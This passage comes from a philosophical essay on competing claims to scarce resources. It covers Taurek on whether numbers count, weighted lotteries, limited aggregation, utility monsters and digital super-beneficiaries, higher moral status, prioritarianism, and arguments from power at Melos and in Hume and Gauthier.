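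Taurek himself may avoid the contradiction. The argument assumes that a rescuer must prevent the greater of two individual losses, but he thinks she may save one stranger's arm while another stranger dies. He would presumably not require her to prevent a pain of 10 rather than a pain of 9. Many people, however, will find his view less believable than the one Otsuka attacked. Others could reply that circular preferences are acceptable. Cohen mentions Tim Willenken's argument that common-sense morality also has them.

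### Raising one person's chance

In *Save the Five*, Barnett tries to persuade even Taurek's followers. The argument starts from the modest premise that rescuers should raise a person's odds of surviving whenever doing so makes no difference to anyone else.

Six people are numbered 1 to 6. Yesterday somebody rolled a die, and the person whose number came up is now alone on a small island, while the other five are on a big one. The rescuers do not know the result and must decide where to send their only ship. A simpler choice involves just one man, Alex. One button saves him only if the die showed 1, and another saves him only if it did not. Clearly the rescuers should press the second, which gives him a 5/6 chance of being saved instead of 1/6.

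If there is a pair of buttons like this for each of the six, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Pressing the second button for everyone has the same result as sending the ship to the big island. Under every other combination, at least one person has a chance of 1/6 but could have had 5/6 with no change to anybody else's chance. The modest premise therefore implies that the rescuers should send the ship to the big island.

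A follower of Taurek might accept this but say that the case changes once the rescuers know who is where. Barnett asks what they would have to know. Learning that the person alone is second in alphabetical order, or seeing her photograph, surely makes no difference. Knowing all six lives in detail might matter, but then Taurek's permission would apply only to rescuers who know everyone well and care specially about no one, and few rescuers meet both conditions.

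This is probably the best argument for saving the five when all six are strangers. Its weakness is that the chances reflect the rescuers' ignorance. David may need the whole drug because of a condition he was born with. If so, he never had a five-in-six chance of being in the larger group, and it would be little comfort to tell him that the policy gave him good odds.

Taurek makes a similar point about a shared evacuation ship on a volcanic island. If the islanders buy the ship together and none of them knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, they could all agree that the captain should save the larger number, because this gives each of them the best chance. Taurek does not object to counting numbers in this way. But if most of the islanders live permanently in the north and a few in the south, the southerners know that this policy will always leave them behind, so the same payment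 buys them less. They could reasonably insist on a fairer policy or a lower price. Parfit agrees that it would be unfair to charge David a full share for a rescue service that would always save the other five first. He proposes that the five pay David's share.

### Saving the five, tossing a coin or holding a lottery

A rescuer who owns the drug and has no favourites could save the five outright, toss a coin, or draw one of the six names at random and save whichever side that person is on. Jens Timmermann proposed the draw, which gives the five a 5/6 chance of being saved and the one a 1/6 chance.

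| Procedure | David's chance | Each stranger's chance | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Hold the weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 4.3 |

Flipping the coin saves two fewer lives on average than saving the five, and the lottery saves about two-thirds of a life fewer. Both give David some chance of survival. Parfit accepts that there is a case for giving him one but thinks the five lives outweigh it. David has done nothing to deserve his position, and in a way it is unfair that more people happen to need the drug in smaller doses. But if the coin comes up for David, the others suffer the bad luck instead.

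Tossing a coin to decide which group to save, rather than always saving the larger one, has an expected loss of half the difference between the groups, because half the time it saves the smaller one. With one person against two, the expected loss is half a life, and the coin gives one person an even chance of being saved. With 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001, the expected loss is still half a life, but the coin gives a million people that chance. The coin looks much more attractive in the second case, which suggests that fairness and lives saved both matter, and that no single procedure is right for every pair of groups.

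Sung (2022) argues in *Never Just Save the Few* that even someone who is nearly certain that Taurek is right should not pick David without tossing a coin. Saving the five is permissible if numbers don't count and required if they do, so it is the safe choice. The argument does not work against a rescuer who suspects that she has a duty to toss a coin, because she might act wrongly by saving the five outright. Sung accepts this, and reads Taurek as suggesting the coin toss without requiring it.

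### Many small losses against one large one

Someone can count lives without adding up losses of every size. On the view called limited aggregation, smaller losses can together outweigh a larger one only if each is close enough to it in size. Five deaths therefore outweigh one, and many lost legs might also outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

Suppose smaller losses count against a larger one only if each is at least a quarter of its size. In the water case, each of the five would lose 2 and the woman would lose 6. Since 2 is a third of 6, the five losses can be added together, and their total of 10 outweighs her 6. If a hundred people would instead lose 0.1 each, the total would still be 10, but each loss would be too small to count, so the woman would have the stronger claim. Taurek would compare her with one other person at a time, so he would see no reason to prefer the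 others in either version.

Parfit asks what could justify such a limit. Perhaps we want to help whoever would end up worst off. But then the limit should disappear when the single person would not be worst off, and he thinks it does. Few people would save one person with arthritis from going blind if they could instead save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Parfit also imagines someone who faces a day of agony while many others each face a day of minor pain. If a thousand such minor pains would be worse for that one person than the agony, it is hard to see why they should be less bad when a thousand people have one each.

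He suggests that people who are not consequentialists can agree that the many small pains are the worse outcome and still hold that the person in agony has the more urgent claim. This position is reasonable, but it can lead to circular choices, which was Otsuka's complaint against Taurek. Suppose one person faces death, which counts as a loss of 1,000, ten people face losses of 300 each, and a hundred face losses of 90 each. Under the quarter rule, the ten outweigh the death by 3,000 to 1,000, and the hundred outweigh the ten by 9,000 to 3,000. But the death outweighs the hundred, because 90 is less than a quarter of 1,000. Someone who believes in a limit can break the circle by ignoring any loss that is too small to compare with the largest one present. She would then help the hundred when only they and the ten need help, but help the ten when the dying person needs help too, even though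 she would not save that person.

### A duty to save the many and a licence to take

These arguments concern how a rescuer should use what she has, so none of them shows that the five may take the drug from David. Taurek thought that the five would be murderers if they attacked David and took his drug, and that David and anyone helping him could rightly resist. Someone who thinks Taurek is wrong about numbers can still agree with him about this, because others do not always have the right to enforce a duty to help.

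Barnett's reasoning does not by itself support theft, because its premise is about helping people when this affects nobody else. Suppose one of six people owns the drug and needs all of it. Somebody equally likely to be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of surviving under a rule that lets the others take it, and only 1/6 under a rule that forbids this. To justify theft on these grounds, we would need the much less modest premise that a person's chance of survival should be raised even by taking what belongs to someone else.

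Numbers matter more when the resource is shared. A Coast Guard captain who sails south to save a few friends, leaving many people in the north, uses a ship that the northerners partly own. Taurek thinks people would see this as violating the northerners' rights, whereas few would say the same of a private citizen in her own boat. The woman's well is like the private boat, so a larger group has no claim to it merely because it is larger. Some deontologists make an exception for catastrophes, which might apply if enough people were at risk.

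### Claimants created in order to claim

If numbers strengthen a claim, a group can strengthen its claim by growing. Suppose the woman may count her own interests at three times their impartial weight. Her 6 units then count as 18, so she may keep the water even if nine neighbours would gain 2 units each. If the neighbours have one more child who would also gain 2, their total rises to 20 and she has to release the water.

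Suppose a rescuer must choose between two people, each with an even chance of being saved, and one side then grows to two people and later to ten. If the rescuer tosses a coin, the person on the other side still has a 1/2 chance. A weighted lottery reduces her chance to 1/3 and then 1/11. If the rescuer always saves the larger number, she has no chance once the second person joins the other side. Taurek's view, which favors the coin toss, therefore has an advantage he did not claim for it, since nobody can improve their chances by multiplying.

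It would still be wrong to ignore the newcomers. A child whose parents had her to strengthen their group's claim to water gets as thirsty as any other child, and she had no part in the plan. But a group cannot claim water now for members it only intends to create, because people who do not exist yet are not thirsty.

A better response makes the people who chose to grow responsible for the shortage. If the neighbours foresaw it and have supplies of their own, their children should drink from those before anyone asks the woman for hers. This resembles Parfit's suggestion that the five should pay David's share of a service that favours them. Similarly, the southerners on Taurek's island would have even more reason to reject a policy of saving the larger number if the northerners could enlarge their majority whenever they liked. The southerners could fairly insist on shares that do not change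 with the size of each community. Such limits need not depend on proving motives, which would be difficult because most people who have children are not trying to outnumber anybody. But the limits cannot cover every case, because if the parents have nothing left and the child is dying, refusing to count her punishes her for what they did.

### Whether exact copies count separately

Suppose a machine could make an exact copy of a person, including her memories. One of the five uses it four times and now has five bodies. If one copy can be in pain while another is comfortable, they are two subjects, and relieving one does not help the other. Five thirsty copies would then have five thirsts, and an impartialist should count them all. The count is less clear if the copies' minds are always identical. Some people would count five experiences, and others would count one experience happening in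 five places.

If a copy dies an hour after the machine made her and another survives, nearly all her memories and plans continue, unlike those of an ordinary person who dies. Someone who thinks, as Parfit did, that what matters in survival is the continuation of a person's psychology could treat her death as a small loss. A choice between David's life and the lives of five new copies would then be closer to one against one than to one against five. But someone who thinks each copy loses her own future will count five deaths. After thirty years apart, the copies would have different friends and work, and someone with either view would count them as five people.

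Copies also make it harder for Taurek to answer Kamm's second argument. He could say that Al's death and Bob's are bad in different ways, but if Al and Bob are exact copies, the deaths differ only in who dies. Taurek would insist that this is the difference he meant. Anyone who thinks it is too small to matter between copies has some reason to think that the lives of ordinary strangers can also balance each other, and that a third life can tip the balance.

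A person who copies herself to outnumber her neighbours and each of her copies have less excuse than a parent who has children for the same purpose, because each copy, unlike a child, remembers making the plan. On Locke's account of the self, a person is responsible for the past actions she is conscious of having done, so all five would be responsible for the crowd at the well. The woman could reasonably ask them to divide one person's share among themselves, at least while none of them is in danger of dying.

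## Whether a greater capacity for well-being gives a stronger claim

Refusing to add up different people's gains does not help the woman against a single claimant who would gain more than she does. Suppose a visitor called Vera would get all 10 units from the water herself. She could claim it on either of two grounds:

- She gains more from the water than the woman does.
- Her gains count for more than equal gains to the woman.

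In the first case, Vera gains 10 units, each of which matters as much as one of the woman's 6. In the second, she might gain only 2, but each would count five times as much, which also comes to 10. Impartialists can easily accept the first claim, but the second conflicts with equal consideration of interests.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and "super-patient" for a being with a higher moral status than a human. The same being could be both.

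### Nozick's utility monster

The best-known super-beneficiary is the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It gains enormously more from any sacrifice other people make than they lose. Nozick thought this was embarrassing for utilitarians, because their theory seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

Suppose the woman and Vera are to divide *R* litres of water. The woman gets 1 unit of well-being from each litre and Vera gets *k* units. If the woman keeps *x* litres, the total is

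*x* + *k*(*R* − *x*) = *kR* − (*k* − 1)*x*.

With constant returns, whenever *k* is greater than 1, the total falls with every litre the woman keeps, so she should keep nothing. This holds whether *k* is 1,000 or 1.01, so a claimant who is only slightly more efficient than everybody else takes the whole supply.

Returns to water are not constant, of course. The first litre of the day relieves thirst and the thousandth goes on the lawn. A common way to represent this is to let well-being rise with the logarithm of the amount, so that each doubling adds the same benefit. If Vera's benefits are *k* times as large as the woman's, the total is now

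ln *x* + *k* ln(*R* − *x*).

It is highest when one more litre would do the same good for either of them, so 1/*x* = *k*/(*R* − *x*), or *x* = *R*/(*k* + 1). When *k* is 1, they split the water equally. When *k* is 100, diminishing returns still leave the woman some water, but only about 1%, or roughly 10 litres out of 1,000.

The result depends on what makes Vera efficient. In the calculation above, she feels every benefit a hundred times as strongly. Suppose instead that she needs a hundredth as much water as the woman to reach any given level of well-being. Her well-being is then ln(100(*R* − *x*)), which equals ln 100 + ln(*R* − *x*). The ln 100 is the same however the water is divided, so the best division is half each. A being that needs little is therefore a much smaller threat to the woman than one that feels a great deal, although people could call both efficient.

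### How such beings could exist

Shulman and Bostrom think people could eventually build super-beneficiaries as conscious minds running on computers. They list nine routes, and think this variety makes it more likely that at least one will work. The first is the ease of copying software, which could produce enormous populations. A critic writing for Arb Research, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that digital minds could outnumber humans without using resources more efficiently. Other routes concern efficiency more directly.

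Digital minds could have a low cost of living. They would not need housing or transport, and they would not suffer from bad weather, disease or ageing. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of the hardware that supports them to fall well below the cost of supporting a human body. They imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. If a month is equally good for each of them, an impartialist who has to choose should clearly keep the ten minds running. Someone who refuses to add up gains across individuals might agree, because each of the ten would get twelve months and the human only one. But if the same energy went to 120 minds for a month each, no single mind would gain more than the human, and only someone who adds up their gains would have to prefer them.

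The ratio of 120 to 1 is an illustration, not an estimate, and the critic finds little evidence in the paper that digital subsistence would be cheap. The critic also questions what follows from a low cost of living. Many states give disabled people extra benefits because they need more to live on, and few people call this unfair. A human with expensive needs could likewise ask for a larger income than a digital mind. This is a good reply if there is enough for everybody to live on, but otherwise the ratio matters a great deal, since keeping one human alive would mean switching off 120 digital minds.

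Speed is a second route to greater well-being. Processors already run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a person. If it had a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, Shulman and Bostrom would count that as a thousand years of life. At first, the cost of hardware would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so a fast mind gets about as much experience from each unit of computing as a slow one. But it can keep buying more life at nearly the same price, while a rich human soon runs out of ways to make a day much better.

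Suppose the woman's well-being is 100 ln *x* and Vera, who can always buy more time, gains 2 units from every litre. One more litre is worth 100/*x* to the woman, which falls to 2 when she has 50 litres. She should therefore keep 50 litres whether the supply holds 1,000 or 1,000,000, and Vera should get the rest. As the supply grows, the woman's share shrinks towards zero even though she never loses a litre. (This changes when Vera gets close to the limits of her technology and extra speed becomes expensive.)

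Vera might also have more intense feelings. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made human pains more intense than human pleasures, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose every chance to reproduce, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could make pleasures as intense as the worst torments, and perhaps more intense than anything a human brain can feel. They could also remove the boredom and tolerance that weaken human pleasures over time. But the critic observes that a mind that never tired of one pleasure might do nothing else, which would be a poor life if the best lives contain a balance of different goods.

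The critic also suspects that all conscious minds have the same maximum intensity of pleasure, because it is so hard to say what would make one individual's pleasure stronger than another's. A commenter replied that if one person's worst pain is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's is 40 times as intense as theirs, no scale can give the two people equal greatest pleasures and also equal worst pains. The critic accepted that this probably refutes the simple version of the proposal. So Vera may have more intense pleasures than the woman, but nobody has a reliable way to measure by how much.

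If well-being consists in getting what one wants, designers could produce it by making minds that want very little. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a desire that at least fourteen stars exist and a desire that somebody presses a certain red button at least once. Some philosophers hold that satisfying unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, does not add to well-being. Designers could avoid this objection by giving digital minds ordinary desires for friendship, knowledge and achievement, and satisfying them in virtual reality using few resources.

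But easily satisfied desires give Vera little claim to the water. If all she wants is for fourteen stars to exist, she already has everything she wants. Such desires may be a reason to create many beings like her, if creating satisfied beings makes the world better, but they are not a reason to give more to one who already exists. To be a utility monster, she would have to keep acquiring new desires that take more resources to satisfy.

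Shulman and Bostrom also consider the size of minds. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most well-being from the same resources. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only by coincidence. They conclude that a simple utilitarian would have to give everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They do not recommend this, and instead propose a division that would leave both humans and super-beneficiaries very well off.

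### Whether equal gains can count for more

The second claim does not require Vera to gain more than the woman. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, defends a view that could support it. He uses "unitarianism" for the view that similar interests count equally whether they belong to people or to animals. He prefers a hierarchy, in which animals matter for their own sake but count for less than people. His argument has two premises. The features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and, unless something prevents it, a being that has more of these features counts for more. (He also thinks that people treat animals appallingly, and that no plausible hierarchy could excuse it.)

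A simple version of this view multiplies each gain by the status of whoever receives it. If Vera has twice the woman's status, she needs to gain just over 3 units from the water to outweigh the woman's gain of 6. Kagan accepts that there could be beings with a higher status than ours, and finds this humbling but not unacceptable.

Kagan is more worried about differences among ordinary adults. If status rises smoothly with mental capacity, a very thoughtful woman's thirst counts slightly more than her duller neighbour's. Sebo (2019), reviewing the book in which Kagan develops his theory, asks whether we are prepared to say that humans and ants have equal status and, if not, whether we would say that some humans have a higher status than others. Kagan's solution is to judge moral rules by how well real people could follow them. People cannot reliably measure fine differences in capacity, so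 the best rules would probably recognise only about six levels of status, with all normal adults at the same level. There might be a few more levels if we met superior beings.

This keeps ordinary adults equal, but partly because nobody is good at measuring the differences between them, which many of them will find disappointing. Kagan's other premises are also controversial. The review essay *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) rejects his claims that moral standing is ultimately a matter of agency and that unitarianism demands too much. In *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, Crummett (2020) argues that Kagan's objection to how unitarians would distribute goods also applies, with some changes, to Kagan's own view.

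Unitarians can also explain many of the judgments that seem to favour hierarchy. Like Singer, they can say that someone who rescues a woman rather than a mouse from a fire saves the one with more to lose.

### Whether anyone could rank above persons

The philosopher Allen Buchanan holds that all persons have the same moral status. On the view he favours, a being is a person if it has the capacity to reason practically, to hold others to account and to be held to account itself. Once it has this capacity, how well it reasons doesn't affect its status. Improving a person's reasoning would therefore not make them a higher kind of being. On this view, Vera's superior mind gives her no higher moral status than the woman.

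McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, tries to show that a higher moral status than ours is at least conceivable. Hardly anyone believes people are literally inviolable, he notes, since most of us would accept killing one innocent person if nothing else could prevent the murder of enough others. Suppose that number is about 1,000. McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person might be justified to save 950 or even 900 supra-persons, and that killing one supra-person might be justified only to save 1,100 or 2,000 ordinary people.

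These differences are small compared with a utility monster's. If 950 supra-persons count as much as 1,000 people, each counts for about 1.05 people, and even the figure of 2,000 only doubles a supra-person's protection against being killed. McMahan also supposes that supra-persons have longer lives and a greater capacity for well-being. They would then lose more than we would by dying, so a unitarian could accept many of his figures without giving supra-persons a higher status. To test for status alone, we would have to imagine a supra-person with exactly as much to lose as the woman. It is much harder to believe that 950 such beings are worth 1,000 people.

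McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our existing capacities would not be enough. But enhancement might produce new capacities, as evolution did when it turned our ancestors' minds into ours. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that people wrongly believe they have. Or they might experience other individuals' mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. McMahan admits that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea of a single threshold, with us above it and every animal below it, "too congenial to be true".

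Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks that a higher moral status is probable, not just conceivable. He distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no improvement matters, from weak ones, above which only large improvements matter. For example, a language school puts students of slightly different ability in the same intermediate class, but moves much better students up. Personhood could work the same way, so that all existing people have equal status but a far superior being would have a higher one.

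Agar's positive argument for a fourth moral status starts from the three we already recognise, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons. Agar argues that since practical reasoning can improve without limit, it would be surprising if there were no status higher than that of persons. We can't describe this status because understanding it would require a higher form of reasoning, but we could accept the word of sincere beings capable of that reasoning, as students accept surprising theorems from better mathematicians.

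Three cases are not many to generalise from, particularly when one is that a rock has zero status. The comparison with mathematics is not very reassuring either, because a mathematician takes nothing from her students by persuading them of a theorem, whereas Vera would be judging her own claim to the water. Even if Vera were completely sincere, the woman would have good reason to ask for an argument she could follow.

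Agar also worries about what a higher status would permit. Researchers may not experiment on one person to find treatments for others, but they do experiment on monkeys to find treatments for people. Perhaps people have this protection because they are capable of practical reason. Or perhaps they have it because nobody involved has a higher status, in which case they would lose it when beings like Vera arrived. Agar favours the second explanation because, in every other case we know, beings with a higher status seem to be permitted to use those below them. He concludes that it would be wrong to create beings like Vera, even if they always treated us as morality requires.

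The first explanation is more convincing. A patient can refuse an experiment, give her reasons and blame a doctor who ignores them, and she can still do so after Vera arrives. It would be very odd if she lost her right to refuse without changing at all. Someone who accepts the first explanation can give Vera's gains more weight when an official divides the water from a new spring, and still deny that Vera may use the woman's body or kill her.

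### The separateness of persons

Nozick shared Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. If the woman gives up 6 units so that Vera can have 10, Vera's gain doesn't compensate her for the loss, whereas a later benefit to herself would.

Some people take the separateness of persons to show that nobody should add up different people's gains. But this does not protect anyone from a utility monster, because the monster's whole gain goes to one individual, and it can make the problem worse. Suppose Vera would gain 10 units and a thousand people would each lose 6. A utilitarian would side with the thousand, whose losses total 6,000. Someone who compares claims one pair at a time, and always favours the larger, would side with Vera.

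Others conclude that it is wrong to impose a loss on anyone without compensating her. This would protect the woman, but it would also protect a millionaire from a tax that feeds starving children, since the tax does not compensate him either. Nozick was willing to oppose such taxes. Anyone unwilling to oppose them must explain which losses the woman may refuse.

The most defensible conclusion is that people are not resources for producing well-being, so nobody may take what belongs to them or use them just because somebody else would gain more. This restriction applies to Vera as well as to the five. The woman needs it more here than she did before, because a prerogative of limited size stops protecting her once Vera's gain is large enough. If Vera would gain 1,000 units from the water, the woman would have to count her own 6 at about 167 times their impartial weight to be permitted to keep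 them, and Vera's gain could always be larger. But the official cannot use a restriction on taking to decide who should get a new spring that nobody owns.

### Doubts that anyone can imagine such a being

Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life. Chappell agrees in *Negative Utility Monsters*, and suspects that this is why Nozick's example seems so damning. People who try to imagine the monster instead picture an already happy creature becoming a little happier. Sacrificing everyone for that small gain would be terrible, but a utilitarian would also oppose it, because it would lower total well-being.

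A very long life might seem to provide the missing well-being. Chappell doubts this, because it would seem foolish to give up fifty certain extra years of good life for an even chance of a hundred years or instant death. A hundred good years may therefore be less than twice as valuable as fifty, perhaps because people can complete their most important projects in a normal lifetime. (The example is not conclusive, since a cautious person might refuse the gamble even if a hundred years were exactly twice as good.)

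There is less reason to think that suffering has a limit. Chappell therefore imagines a monster that cannot die and is in constant agony. An official has a large stock of unowned resources. Any amount of these that would relieve a human's mild suffering for a week would spare the monster a year of torture. Utilitarians would give the monster everything, and Chappell finds this very plausible. If he is right, it is not absurd to let one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's.

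This is a strong argument against the idea that a single being can never have the best claim to everything. It gives less support to the claim of a being like Vera, who is not suffering. Doubts about extreme bliss also have little bearing on the more modest beings that Shulman and Bostrom describe. Anyone can imagine a mind that lives as well as a human on a hundredth of the energy.

### Giving priority to the worse off

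Chappell's second explanation of the different reactions is that people care more about benefits to those who are worse off, which is the central idea of prioritarianism. The monster in agony is worse off than anyone else, so its needs come first. Nozick's monster starts at an ordinary level and would end up far better off than its victims.

How quickly the weight falls determines whether a large enough gain to Vera can always make up for its lower weight. If it can, priority only slows the transfer to her. Suppose again that the woman gets 1 unit from each litre and Vera gets 100, and that both start from zero. The table shows the woman's best share when the value of a person's well-being *u* increases in four different ways.

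| Priority to the worse off | Moral value of well-being *u* | Woman's share of the water |
|---|---|---|
| None | *u* | 0 |
| Mild | √*u* | about 1% |
| Strong | ln *u* | 50% |
| Very strong | −1/*u* | about 91% |

Priority can stop the transfer, but only if it is strong. With mild priority, the woman's share is 1/(*k* + 1), as it was with logarithmic returns, and it shrinks towards zero as Vera becomes more efficient. With strong priority, the woman keeps half, however efficient Vera is. With very strong priority, Vera's share falls as she becomes more efficient, because she needs so little water to be better off than the woman.

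Giving strong priority to the worse off creates a different problem. Chappell mentions Theron Pummer's "priority monster", a being so much worse off than the rest of us that the slightest relief for it could justify great harm to everyone else. Utilitarians would refuse to impose such harm for a trivial benefit. A prioritarian who gives the worse off enough weight to protect the woman from Vera may have to sacrifice her to the priority monster.

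### Accepting the result

An impartialist can also accept that the monster should have the resources. Chappell considers what should happen if the resources already belong to people who would die without them. To keep the case simple, he assumes that there will be no future generations whatever we do. He finds it much less obvious here that we should sacrifice ourselves to the monster in agony, but thinks the view is perfectly defensible. He reasons that his own death would be very bad for him, but not nearly as bad as centuries of torture would be for the monster. He suggests that people who disagree may be unfairly favouring whoever happens to hold the resources.

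This reply is persuasive about relief from agony, where most people are already inclined to accept the monster's claim. It is much less persuasive if the people must die to make a happy being happier. An impartialist can still insist that the larger gain matters more, but her only argument for this is the principle that Nozick's example was meant to test.

Those who reject the result may already accept similar reasoning about animals. The forum essay *Humans are utility monsters* claims that most people have always respected utility monsters. If a man thinks he may kill a pig for dinner because humans have richer lives, it is hard to see how he could object when Vera, whose life is far richer than his, wants to do the same to him. He could appeal to a threshold between him and the pig, but he would then have to explain why no higher threshold could matter in the same way. He could object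 more simply if he denied that a richer life gives anyone a right to kill.

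## Whether strength or better use of resources gives a right to displace

Vera claimed the water because of how much good it would do her. People who have driven others off their land have more often claimed that they were strong enough to take it, or that they would put it to better use. Neither claim depends on having a greater capacity for well-being. A conqueror may be no happier than the people he conquers, and a farmer who gets ten times as much food from a field as a hunter did may feel no more than the hunter.

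### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, an island that Spartans had colonised. The Melians had stayed out of the war until the Athenians plundered their territory. Before attacking, the Athenian generals sent envoys who offered to let the Melians keep their country if they became allies and paid tribute.

In Thucydides' *Melian Dialogue*, the Athenian envoys say both sides know that "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel", and that when power is unequal, the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. They set aside the usual justifications, that Athens earned its empire by defeating the Persians or that the Melians have wronged it. They add that gods and men rule wherever they can, that Athens did not invent this law, and that the Melians would act on it too if they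 had the power.

Since the envoys will not discuss justice, the Melians appeal to Athens's interests. They argue that everyone benefits from a custom that lets people in danger ask for fair treatment, and that Athens will need it badly if its empire ever falls. The envoys answer that they do not fear the end of their empire, and that their subjects would take mercy for weakness. The Melians refused the terms. When the city surrendered after a siege, the Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children as slaves and sent 500 colonists to live there.

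The claim that the strong rule wherever they can describes how states behave. Even if it had no exceptions, it would not give Athens a right to Melos, just as people do not gain a right to lie because everyone lies when it benefits them. The Melians would have done the same, but that does not give Athens the right either. A burglar wrongs a householder even if the householder would have burgled him given the chance.

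The envoys' more interesting claim is that questions of right do not arise between parties so unequal in power, which is different from claiming that Athens has a right to the island. Some later philosophers have defended a version of the envoys' claim without trying to excuse a massacre.

### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that rules of justice, by which he meant mainly rules of property, exist only because they are useful. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he argues for this by considering circumstances in which they would not be useful. If nature gave everyone all they could want, nobody would call anything "mine". If people cared about each other as much as about themselves, they would not need boundaries between their fields. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for seizing whatever will save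 him, whoever owns it.

He then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He concludes that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. They could not own anything and would have to hand over whatever we wanted at once, and only our kindness would protect them.

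Gentle treatment is worth having, and it would have saved the men of Melos. But if the woman at the well were owed only gentle treatment, she would need other people's permission to keep her water, and they could withdraw that permission whenever they liked.

Hume thought that we stand in this position towards animals. He also wrote that the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" ourselves in the same position towards them, and to drop all restraints of justice and even humanity. The wording suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken. By his own test they must have been, since any people that can burn a crop or ambush a patrol can make its resentment felt. But this defence of the Indians is uncomfortable, because it makes their rights depend on their ability to hurt others.

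Hume's argument also depends on whose benefit counts. Property would be useless to the strong, who can take what they want without it, but extremely useful to the creatures. Elsewhere he measures the usefulness of justice by its benefits to the public. If the public includes the creatures, justice is useful. Hume needs a reason to exclude them, and their weakness doesn't seem to be one, since he already accepts that their suffering matters enough for us to owe them kindness.

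### Justice as mutual advantage

The contemporary version of this idea starts from self-interest. In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier considers the problem that Ann and Beth faced, where everyone does worse if each person pursues only her own aims. Rational people therefore have reason to accept limits on what they do, provided others do too. For Gauthier, moral principles are the limits such people would agree to. As Margaret Moore explains in *Gauthier's contractarian morality*, a theory like this can easily account for morality's authority, because it can give someone who cares about nobody else a reason to follow the rules.

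The price is that a party's claims depend on what it brings to the agreement. Suppose that the settlers across the valley from Ruth's town could seize the town's water and gain 10 units. Let *c* be what the town's resistance would cost them, and *g* what they would gain from peace, for instance through trade. They do better by respecting the town's possession only if

*g* > 10 − *c*, which is the same as *g* + *c* > 10.

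If peace is worth 7 to the settlers and they would lose 5 in a fight, the sum is 12 and they have reason to accept rules that protect the town's water. If the townspeople can neither harm the settlers nor supply anything they want, the sum is zero. The settlers would then gain nothing by agreeing to rules, and the town would have no claim against them.

Gauthier softens this with the condition that someone who wants to cooperate with others may not first make them worse off to improve her own position. So if the settlers want to trade with the town, they may not steal its water and then offer to sell it back. But the condition protects only those whose cooperation is worth having.

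Critics often object that the theory excludes infants and people with severe mental disabilities, who cannot agree to anything. Eggers replies in *Applied ethics* that the agreement is hypothetical, so nobody has to be able to give actual consent. This is correct but answers only part of the objection. A guardian could speak for a disabled child in an imaginary negotiation, but would have nothing to bargain with if the child had nothing the others wanted and could do them no harm.

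### What is missing from the argument from power

A right to displace people would have to include some duty on their part to give way, and strength does not create that duty. If the Melians had accepted everything the envoys said, fear would have given them a reason to surrender. But the Athenians, like Stirner's tiger, would have had no grounds for complaint if the Melians had poisoned the Athenians' wine that night. Justice as mutual advantage does not create the duty either, because although it can free the strong from any duty to the weak, it then also frees the weak from any duty to the strong.

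The verdicts also reverse when power shifts. Suppose peace with the town is worth 4 to the settlers and a fight would cost them 3. The sum is 7, so the town has no claim to its water. The town then buys a cannon, which raises the cost of a fight to 8 and the sum to 12. The townspeople now have a right to the water they were already drinking, and they will lose that right if the cannon rusts. Gauthier's condition might stop the settlers from wrecking the cannon while they still gain from cooperation, but it would not stop them from waiting for it to rust. Athens lost the war in 404 BC, and by its envoys' reasoning it would have had no grounds for complaint if the Spartans had treated it as it had treated Melos.

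A defender can accept all this and say that claims really do come and go with power, but that makes the deeper mistake of confusing a person's reason for complying with what she owes. A man may repay a loan only because the lender could sue him. If the lender loses the paperwork, the man loses his motive for paying but still owes the money. Similarly, the town's cannon gives others a motive to respect its claims, but the town would still have those claims without it. Hume thought that justice spread from families to societies, and then to dealings between societies, as people interacted more. This plausibly explains how the strong came to respect rules, but it does not settle who is wronged when they break them.

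Gauthier could answer that his critics have no reply to a powerful person who asks why she should meet an obligation that nobody can enforce. They may be unable to persuade her, but that is again a problem about her motives. His theory is still useful as practical advice. A weaker community that wants to keep its water should try to become hard to rob and worth trading with, even though its right to the water doesn't depend on either.

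### Locke on labour and waste

The argument from better use looks more respectable, because it seems to offer something to everyone. Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), assumes that God gave the earth to all people in common, and asks how anybody could come to own part of it without getting everybody's consent. His answer has three steps:

1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour.
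2. A man who gathers acorns or ploughs a field mixes his labour with it and makes it his, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others.
3. He may keep only as much as he can use before it spoils, and anything more belongs to other people.

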